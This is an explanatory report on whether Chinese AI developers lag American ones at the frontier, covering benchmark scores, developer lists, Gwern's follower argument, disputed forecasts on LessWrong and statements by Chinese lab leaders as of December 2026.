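# Whether China lags the United States at the AI frontier, and what counts of leading developers show

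## What the AI frontier is and who works at it

The AI frontier consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the companies that build them. Nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. Mistral of France is the only European developer that observers regularly list with them. As of early December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from the United States, and the strongest that anyone can download come from China. Researchers, investors and governments disagree about how far China trails and whether it will stay behind. They disagree partly about facts, but a surprising amount of the disagreement arises because people use "frontier", "open" or "behind" in different senses.

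### Models, developers and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Such models often also have the largest datasets and the most computing power behind them, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Developers usually reach the frontier that way, but a model that got there with less of both would still count. The date matters because a model's rank can change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because American companies had released newer models.

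A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier models itself. Many large AI businesses do not, including Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for paying customers. In August 2026 Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts that at twice what OpenAI had handled at the end of March through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. How near the top a company must be to count as a frontier developer is disputed, and the number in each country depends heavily on the answer.

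Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the parameters adjusted during training. Users of a closed model instead send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves for models released with their training data and code as well. Hardly any developers near the frontier release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. Openness has never been a fully reliable guide to whether a model is Chinese, and it is becoming less reliable. In November, Alibaba launched its newest flagship without releasing the weights, and two weeks later Amazon published the weights of its own flagship.

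Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Luong's figures for the largest models of 2025 are 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The formula overestimates the compute for Qwen3-Max. The model has a trillion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, some fourteen times Luong's figure. This is probably because it uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. If only the active parameters count, Luong's figure implies roughly 70 billion of them at a time. A model can therefore have a very large number of parameters and take fairly little compute to train. Compute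 is also only an input, so a country can be far behind on compute and much less far behind on what its models can do.

People measure what models can do with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Many headline rankings combine several benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index combines nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each for office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. One test, FrontierCode 2.0, consists of 132 programming tasks from real software projects. The graders judge whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. The questions or answers are private for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for a model to do well by having seen them in training.

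A score means almost nothing without its date, the version of the tests and the effort setting. When Artificial Analysis switched to the new tests, the gap between the leader and the best Chinese open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The Chinese models had not become worse, so the new tests probably separate models that the old ones had scored close together. Scores also depend on effort, meaning how much computation the user lets a model spend on its answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the lowest setting and 58 on the highest, which cost ten times as much.

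### Three questions that get run together

"Is China behind?" can mean at least three things: which country has the best model, how many companies each country has near the top, or how long the follower takes to reach the leader's earlier level.

Arden and Belmar are two invented countries whose AI models take a test with no maximum score. The best models from Arden's three AI companies score 100, 78 and 71. Those from Belmar's five score 96, 95, 95, 94 and 93. Arden has the best model, but if "near the top" means within ten points of the leader, Belmar has five companies near the top and Arden has one. If it means within three points, Belmar has none.

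Suppose Arden's leader has been gaining two points a month. It passed 96 two months ago, so Belmar is two months behind. If the leader had been gaining half a point a month, the same four-point gap would put Belmar eight months behind. This lag is different from the time Belmar will need to reach 100, which depends on how fast Belmar itself improves. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report on the same day that Arden leads the world in AI, that Belmar has five of the world's six best AI companies, and that Belmar trails by two months.

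The best model in late 2026 is American, though which one it is depends on the week and the test. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 58 points. The next day, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place with 59, according to Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026). By 17 November, Anthropic was back in first place with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

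Other testers rank the same companies differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 very hard tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, though they note that safety filters lowered both scores by making the models decline some tasks. The previous generation finished in the same order on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's own combined scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

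The one exception is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on it, the best result of any model that Artificial Analysis measured. Kan and colleagues call the test saturated, meaning it no longer tells strong models apart, but that seems a little too strong when the best model still misses a third of the marks. The same model was 12 points behind the leader on the index as a whole, and anyone who quotes only its Terminal-Bench result is picking the one test in nine that a Chinese model won.

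### The developers in December 2026

Sixteen developers come up again and again in arguments about the frontier: six American, nine Chinese and one French.

| Developer | Country | Latest flagship (or model family) | Out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 |
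| xAI (part of SpaceX) | United States | Grok 4.7 | September 2026 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder | October 2026 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | December 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M2.5 | March 2026 |
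| Xiaomi | China | MiMo family | – |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao family | – |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan family | – |
| Baidu | China | Ernie family | – |
| Mistral | France | Mistral family | – |

These sixteen developers differ in strength, and so do the six American ones. Kan and colleagues put Anthropic and OpenAI clearly above everyone else, with Google's best model fifth on their test at 10.9%. Google also shows how fast a company's standing can change. On 27 October its best model had 50 points on the Intelligence Index, eight behind the leader and only four ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A day later a new model put Google first, though initially only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced its general release on 10 November.

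Meta's place depends on the test. In September, its Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with models from OpenAI and Anthropic at programming, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In October, Meta's Muse Wonder came first in one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, but Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places on the index overall.

xAI is harder to pin down, beginning with its name. Musk folded the company into SpaceX, where it became SpaceXAI, and in October said that it would become SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported. Its Grok 4.7 came out in September, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. On 10 November Musk said that the next version, Grok 4.8, was still in training, in EconoTimes' *Musk Says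 Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

Amazon, the latest arrival, published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Two days later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Ergo scored 323, the highest of any American open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

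Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore the best open-weight model from any country, but it may not be the best Chinese model. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max beats both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This is Alibaba's claim about its own product, and a coding result is little evidence of the model's other abilities.

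Scores drop steeply below these two. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both scored 32 on the October index, compared with 58 for the leader and 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models. "Flash" usually marks a lighter version, so the score may understate DeepSeek's abilities. Even so, it is unclear whether DeepSeek, the most famous Chinese AI company, is still at the frontier.

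The other Chinese companies are on the list for different reasons. Luong included MiniMax among the top Chinese laboratories in March 2026, when its newest model was M2.5, though it could easily have replaced that model in the nine months since. Xiaomi, better known for phones, makes MiMo, which is widely used in Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are internet giants with their own model families and very large numbers of users. Wide use is weak evidence that a model is at the frontier, and none of Xiaomi, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu or Mistral had the top result in any of the nine October tests.

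### From "years behind" to "months behind"

In 2023, when ChatGPT was new, people usually measured China's lag in years. DW says the gap was once "up to five years", without giving a date, and had shrunk to a few months by July 2026. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models shows part of this change. All four entries for 2023 are from Meta or Mistral. The first Chinese entry is DeepSeek V2, in May 2024, and nine of the ten entries for 2025 and 2026 are Chinese. The timeline exaggerates the reversal because it leaves out closed models, where American companies put most of their effort. But open-weight models were the ones outsiders could download and check for themselves, which surely did a lot to change minds.

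DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the turning point. It was an open-weight reasoning model that worked through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. It cost less than comparable American models, and its release shook stock markets around the world. Luong describes it as the signal that Chinese laboratories could approach the frontier despite American export controls on advanced chips.

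R1 was a smaller advance in capability than the reaction to it suggests. Raschka calculates that it came out 130 days after a closed model first reached its level. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was only 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, and no market panic followed. The shock seems to have been about who built R1 and how cheaply. Cloutier and colleagues go further and say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike the Chinese models of summer 2026. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but the contrast is plausible.

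On this measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was already only 130 days, or a little over four months, behind in January 2025, when many people still thought the lag was years. They didn't have this figure, because Artificial Analysis only launched the Progress Index in October 2026. The lag seems smaller now than it did in 2023 partly because Chinese companies have been catching up, and partly because people have been slow to recognize their progress.

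## The view that China follows the United States and will keep doing so

In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek-R1 came out, the economist Scott Sumner asked the writer Gwern Branwen whether advanced chips were selling so cheaply in Chinese wholesale markets because demand was low or because smugglers were getting around American export controls. In *The State of Chinese AI*, Branwen (2024) answered that it was both, but mostly low demand, and explained why China might always be a follower in AI.

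He called this an "extreme bear case" and offered it "for the sake of argument". He added that he didn't believe all of it too strongly, because China was far away and he knew no Mandarin.

### Gwern's argument

The argument starts with the claim that China's AI chips are spread among too many owners to train a frontier model. Gwern accepted that mainland China probably had hundreds of thousands of H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for training AI, but they were scattered, a dozen in one place and a thousand in another. A frontier model needs a large data center that one owner can devote to a single training run for three months or more, and nobody can assemble one from chips smuggled in luggage. In the United States, Elon Musk could build a data center with over 100,000 chips in a year or so.

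Owners of scattered chips can still run models or train small ones, but so can all their competitors, which pushes prices down and leaves almost no profit. Developers in this position improve existing models and copy whatever Western companies have just shown to work, such as GPT-4's coding skills or the video generator Sora. Copying is safer than trying something unproven, but cheap copies don't excite customers or investors enough for them to fund huge data centers.

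Gwern also thought that China punished people for taking risks. Founders whose startups failed might have to repay investors with their life savings or apartments, while those who succeeded might end up like Jack Ma of Alibaba, who largely disappeared from public life after criticizing financial regulators in 2020.

Gwern therefore expected China to catch up with any American achievement, but only after the Americans had moved on, so China would always be "just 6 months behind". He expected this to continue even if the United States dropped its export controls. He also thought each increase in scale might be harder to follow than the last.

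This view is less dismissive than it sounds, because a country that stays six months behind must be improving as fast as the leader. The people Gwern was arguing against also put China six months behind, but they expected it to leap ahead at any moment. Both sides therefore predicted that Chinese companies would match American models from six months earlier, so a Chinese company doing this is very little evidence for either view.

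### How his three tests came out

Gwern gave his readers three questions to ask themselves after six, twelve and eighteen months, which means May 2025, November 2025 and May 2026.

One way to test this view is to ask whether AI researchers in May 2025 were reading papers in Mandarin or in English, and which country had produced the result everyone was rushing to imitate. Language is a poor test, since Chinese laboratories also publish in English, as DeepSeek did with R1. The origin of the most imitated result is harder to judge. In early 2025, researchers around the world were rushing to reproduce R1, because DeepSeek had published both the weights and an account of how it trained the model to reason. But R1 was itself a response to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released about four months earlier.

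So people were copying a Chinese model based on an American idea. In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong discussion of forecasts about China, a commenter called garrison said that DeepSeek's models "didn't advance the absolute capabilities frontier", though they might have advanced what a model could do for its cost. That seems right, but Gwern had also written that China was producing no exciting new models, and R1 was exciting, so it seems fairest to call Gwern half right.

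He clearly won the second test, on whether the world's best AI data center would be in mainland China by November 2025. Musk's xAI alone had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus site in Memphis that year. Two months after the deadline, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026, a translated transcript of a conference in Beijing). Lin was comparing national totals, not single sites, but with a difference that large it would be strange if the best site were Chinese.

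The third test was whether people would be using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks in May 2026 because it was "substantially, undeniably better" than any Western one. They weren't. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 9% behind American ones in May and 6% behind in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. The best Chinese counterexample is GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), which reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, where the model does many-step programming work by itself. That ranking covers only one kind of work, though an important one. Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (11 June 2026) still placed the newest Chinese models closely behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

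A remark at the Beijing conference also fits this view. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's principal AI researcher and a former OpenAI employee, said the most meaningful thing China could do was teach people to use products like Claude and ChatGPT better. He mentioned Kimi and Zhipu as alternatives because Claude might not be available in China.

Two wins and a draw is a good result for Gwern, but his last two tests were fairly easy to pass. He would have won the third even if Chinese and American models had been exactly equal in May 2026, because he asked only whether the Chinese models were undeniably better. His tests are good evidence against the view that China was about to leap ahead, but much weaker evidence against the view that the gap is small and shrinking, which the Bloomberg Intelligence figures fit quite well.

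The news since May also hasn't settled whether the lag will stay the same. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap was around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to as much as nine months.

### The dispute over failed forecasts

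Other forecasters did worse than Gwern. LessWrong is an online forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. In 2025, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collected predictions by people well known there and accused them of confidently underrating China and then failing to admit it. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another had written that China had "neither the resources nor any interest in competing with the US" on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.

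The accusation mattered because, if only Western laboratories were serious competitors, a Western pause in AI development might be enough to stop the race. The post's author thought that supporters of a pause had relied on this. One person who largely agreed about the forecasts replied that this last claim was the author's own theory and that events hadn't confirmed it.

*China-AI forecasts*, a longer forecast that the list also links to, calls it "very unlikely" that China could mount a meaningful challenge without significant political reform. It argues that poor countries can grow by adopting existing technology, but that to become rich they need new firms working at the technological frontier, and well-connected elites often obstruct them. This is similar to Gwern's distinction between copying and inventing, applied to a whole economy.

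A commenter objected that national averages are misleading here because China's high technology comes mostly from eight coastal provinces and municipalities, which have 480 million people and half of the country's GDP. Another predicted that if an American laboratory built AGI, China would have its own within about a year, even without stealing it. No one can test this prediction yet, but it has been much more accurate than the original post about how closely Chinese companies would follow.

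Some people replying to the accusation said there was nothing to apologize for. They argued that China still lacked computing power, that its government still valued control, and that it was "fast following, which I think everyone expected". Not everyone had expected this. One participant in the discussion of *China-AI forecasts* had said that the best Chinese laboratories weren't even as good as second-tier American ones, and saw no way for China to catch up quickly except by theft. Leahy defended himself by saying that American companies alone had been driving the race when he spoke. He compared himself to someone who says in 2006 that there is no recession and is blamed in 2008. This defense works for a description of the present, but a claim about risk is at least partly about the future.

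His accuser also overreached by insisting that China had already caught up and was even in the lead. China did not lead in 2025, and as of December 2026 it still does not lead on any broad measure.

As one reply in the LessWrong discussion points out, the belief that actually failed was that Chinese AI was "too far behind to matter". The reaction to R1 refuted it, as does China's present lead in open-weight models. The belief that China had no interest in AGI has also failed, at least for its companies. DeepSeek has told investors that it will put research ahead of quick profits and that its goal is AGI, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Its backers include a state investment fund.

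Gwern's forecast that China would not lead has held up so far. He may have underestimated how useful the followers' models would be, and a country six months behind can still matter a great deal.

### What Chinese laboratory leaders say about the gap

Several heads of Chinese laboratories agree that they are behind. At the Beijing conference on 10 January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned the audience not to read too much into China's success with open-weight models. Because most American models are closed, he said, "the real answer is probably that our gap might still be widening", in ChinaTalk's translation. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* gives a milder version, in which the gap "may not have narrowed". The safest reading is probably that Tang denied that China was catching up and only suggested that it was falling further behind. His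 company had just gone public, so he had little commercial reason to say either.

The moderator then asked for the probability that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang said 20% and called that "already very optimistic". (The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives "less than 20 percent", but Lin says 20% in the transcript.) He said that much American computing power went into next-generation research, while Alibaba's team used most of its computing power just to meet delivery commitments.

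Yao Shunyu was more hopeful and thought the probability "actually quite high", because Chinese companies reproduce every discovery quickly. Yet his account of what China lacks is much like Gwern's. He said that "people still prefer to work on safer problems". Once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams expect to figure it out within months. Far fewer will take on a problem like continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends, because nobody knows yet whether it can be done.

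Yao partly attributed this to Chinese laboratories having started later, which would make it temporary. Lin and Tang both saw younger researchers becoming more willing to take risks. Chinese laboratories had already produced some original work, such as Kimi Linear, a new model design that Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin described at the same event as six to ten times faster. Gwern's claim that Chinese developers only copy was too strong, though the people running the laboratories evidently recognize the tendency to copy.

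In a purported record of an investor meeting, DeepSeek puts itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and hopes to cut the gap to between three and six months, Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the investors on 20 May 2026, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, and the record spread online in July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it at the time. But Fan and Li report that Liang suspended a new funding round, partly out of frustration at the online reports of his comments, which suggests the record was not entirely invented.

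Liang's figure of twelve to eighteen months is two or three times Gwern's, but it describes only DeepSeek, which may not be China's best AI company. Liang was also speaking to people whose money would help pay for more computing power, so he had some reason to stress what DeepSeek couldn't do without it.

Liang Wenfeng seems to share Gwern's worry about scattered resources. He says China has far too many companies building the same kind of model, while the United States has "maybe three" and can concentrate its resources (translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, 2026). He expects three or four serious Chinese competitors to remain. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the number of Chinese laboratories as a strength, because any one of dozens could change the economics of AI. Both could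 be right, because having many competitors helps make AI cheap and hard to stop but makes it harder to gather enough chips for the largest training runs.

Liang and Gwern disagree about what causes the lag, and therefore about how long it will last. In the leaked record, Liang attributes every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reads him as expecting the United States to keep its lead in capability for now, while the hardware restrictions on China gradually become less effective. If he is right, China could stop following once it has enough chips. Gwern thought more chips would change little, because the deeper problem was that too few people in China had good reason to try something unproven.

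## The view that the gap has nearly closed

Gwern and Liang disagree about why China is behind, but both assume it is well behind. In 2026 many people stopped believing this. In April, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the latest edition of its AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. One of the headline findings in its chapter on model abilities, *Technical Performance* (2026), is that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Kimi K3 came out three months later and seemed to confirm this.

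### The Arena ratings behind "effectively closed"

The finding comes from Arena, a website where visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with a version of Elo, the system used to rank chess players. In March 2026, the top-rated American model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503, and the top-rated Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464. The difference was 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

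That percentage means very little. In an Elo system only the differences between ratings matter, and a model that leads another by d points should win this share of the votes between them:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 39 the share is 0.556, so people should prefer Claude's answer to ByteDance's about 56% of the time. Shifting every model's rating by the same number of points would leave that share unchanged but alter the percentage gap between the ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the two ratings would be 2,503 and 2,464, and the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would grow to 8.4%.

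The best American model's small lead in March 2026 supports the view that the gap has nearly closed. It was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese model, which means the American answer should win about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the best American model had a rating above 1,300 and the best Chinese model was below 1,000, according to Rogelberg (2026), so the American answer should have won at least about 85% of the time. The American companies are also not level with each other. OpenAI's best model had 1,481 points in March 2026, 22 behind Anthropic's and only 17 ahead of ByteDance's. If a 39-point gap shows that China isn't at the frontier, a 22-point gap should raise at least some doubt about whether OpenAI is.

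However, the gap on Arena was wider in March 2026 than in February 2025, so "closed" suggests the wrong direction for that period. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405, so people would be expected to prefer the American model only 51% of the time. Nearly all the narrowing happened before the spring of 2025.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of ability. Stanford HAI warns that voters may favor an answer for its length or style even when it is no more correct, and that a high rating may partly reflect how well a developer has adapted its models to Arena. Neither problem obviously favors one country. A more serious worry is that people's questions may be too easy to reveal which model is better.

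### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Moonshot's previous model, K2.6. Its main American rivals were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers voting blind on Arena preferred K3 to both for front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). K3 tied with Sol in Arena's general text ranking.

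Artificial Analysis (2026) ran K3 through its own tests, where it won one and came close in several others.

| Test | Kind of work | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena front-end coding | Building web interfaces | First |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating tasks in business software | First, with 53% |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | Second, behind Fable 5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional tasks done as an agent | 1,668 points, against 1,760 for Fable 5 |
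| Intelligence Index | Nine tests combined | Third, with 57 points |

K3 also had a higher hallucination rate than K2.6, at 51% compared with 39%, even though it answered more questions correctly.

Many commentators took third place to mean that China had caught up with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with the claim that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, as saying that K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year". Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, called the response an overreaction much like the one to DeepSeek-R1.

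By late July, the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, for a newspaper that Alibaba owns. In April, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had argued that DeepSeek's V4 model showed the lead was holding and that export controls were working. Washington was unprepared for the change. Officials had to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow. Some officials suggested sanctions over the alleged theft of American models, and Beijing called the accusations groundless.

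Moorhead's view of K3's capability was probably more accurate than Axios's. On several tests, at least, K3 beat the model Anthropic had sold as its flagship until June, a remarkable result for a Chinese startup. But on the broadest index, it trailed two American models on release day and had dropped to ninth by mid-September. As RANE (2026) pointed out, the comparison also left out Mythos, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public. Axios had warned on release day that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its ability.

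American companies soon overtook K3, but that is not a reason to dismiss it. They also overtake each other regularly, and Google and OpenAI are still considered frontier developers when it happens to them. In September, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026).

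### Bloomberg Intelligence's 3%

The figures newspapers quote most come from Bloomberg Intelligence. It put Chinese models 15% behind American ones early in 2026, 9% behind in May, 6% in June and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. If that trend continued, the gap could close by the end of the year.

The 3% gap comes from LiveBench, a ranking that scores models on questions, puzzles and practical tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the leader's score. DeepSeek's model came sixth, and three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

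A percentage gap makes more sense on LiveBench than on Arena, because a LiveBench score of zero means getting nothing right. But LiveBench scores cannot exceed 100, so the percentage gap can shrink as both models improve, even if the follower keeps losing the same proportion of extra points. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's. If a follower always lost 14% more points than the leader, it would score 43 when the leader scored 50, which is 14% behind. When the leader reached 83.4, the follower would be only 3% behind.

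Part of the gap's fall from 15% to 3% could therefore come from both countries' models nearing the maximum score. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the leader would then have had to start the year with a score of around 50. Chinese models surely got closer on LiveBench in 2026.

The bigger problem is that Chinese models didn't get as close on the Intelligence Index. On its October version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 45% behind Claude Opus 5.5, less than a month after the report that put it 3% behind on LiveBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the October index, was 21% behind. These percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously either, but anyone who quotes the 3% as the size of China's lag needs to explain why LiveBench is the right test.

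"Lowest on record" refers only to Bloomberg Intelligence's own record. On Arena, the gap was 0.4% in February 2025. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the October report, was more careful than many of the people quoting it. He described DeepSeek's model as comparable to the leading American systems but warned that such rankings keep changing.

### Several Chinese companies, at lower prices

The best argument that China has nearly caught up is that so many of its companies have produced strong results. A single strong result could be luck, or a model that happens to suit one test. ByteDance had the top Chinese model on Arena in March. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding. Moonshot followed in July and DeepSeek in September. In July, Lea said in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* that Moonshot's success showed Z.ai's "was not a one-off".

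The March ratings show the same depth. Z.ai (1,454 points), Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) were all ahead of Mistral (1,416) and far ahead of Meta (1,335). If one Chinese laboratory falls behind or runs out of money, another seems ready to take its place. However, the Chinese companies' successes came on different tests, and none of the companies was near the top of every test. With enough companies and enough tests, at least one company will usually be near the top of some test.

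Supporters of this view also point to price. Most users don't need the best model, and Axios argued in July that a slightly worse one could upend the market if it cost 40% less and customers could run it themselves. Many developers seem to agree. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens in the 30 days to 7 October on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. That made it the most used model there, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. OpenRouter doesn't count people who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so its figures are weak evidence about the whole market. But Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) also described Chinese laboratories as increasingly winning customers on price, while the top American systems remained more capable.

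The two arguments are hard to combine because the cheapest Chinese models weren't the ones near the top. In July, an average task on the Intelligence Index cost $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44, $0.32 with GLM-5.2, which scored 51, and $0.94 with K3, which scored 57. K3 was about 10% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04 and scored slightly higher.

Bank of America analysts had found that K3 cost half as much as Sol, according to O'Brien. Both figures can be true, because a price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. K3 was especially slow and wordy on long projects. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model took 56 minutes and cost $10.57 per task on AA-Briefcase, more than Claude Opus 4.8.

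Low prices are weak evidence of better technology. According to 凤凰网, Lea counts more than 1,100 large language models in China, whose developers compete on thin margins, and he thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030. Some Chinese models probably are cheaper to run, but others may be cheap because their owners can't charge more.

### Whether parity on everyday questions carries over to hard ones

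Suppose that 88% of the questions on Arena are so easy that an American and a Chinese model answer them equally well, and voters pick between them at random. On the other 12%, the American model always wins. It would then get half of the 88% plus all of the 12%, or 56% of the votes, which is about what a 39-point lead implies. The real numbers are surely less extreme, but the example shows that a narrow lead in everyday use is compatible with a very large lead on difficult work.

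Stanford HAI's own chapter has some evidence that this was happening in early 2026, when Chinese models led on one finance test but trailed on another. On CorpFin, a test of finding information in credit agreements that can run to over 200 pages, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came first with 68.3% and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max Thinking came second. On Finance Agent, in which models do the work of a junior financial analyst, including research and projections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 63.3%. The best Chinese model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was about nine points behind with 54.5%, and K2.5 got 50.6%.

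Programming benchmarks showed a similar split. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes a known problem in existing software, MiniMax M2.5 scored 75.8%, one point below the leader. On Vibe Code Bench, where a model builds a whole web application from nothing, the best Claude model scored about 57% and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 31%. No Chinese model was among the top fifteen on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

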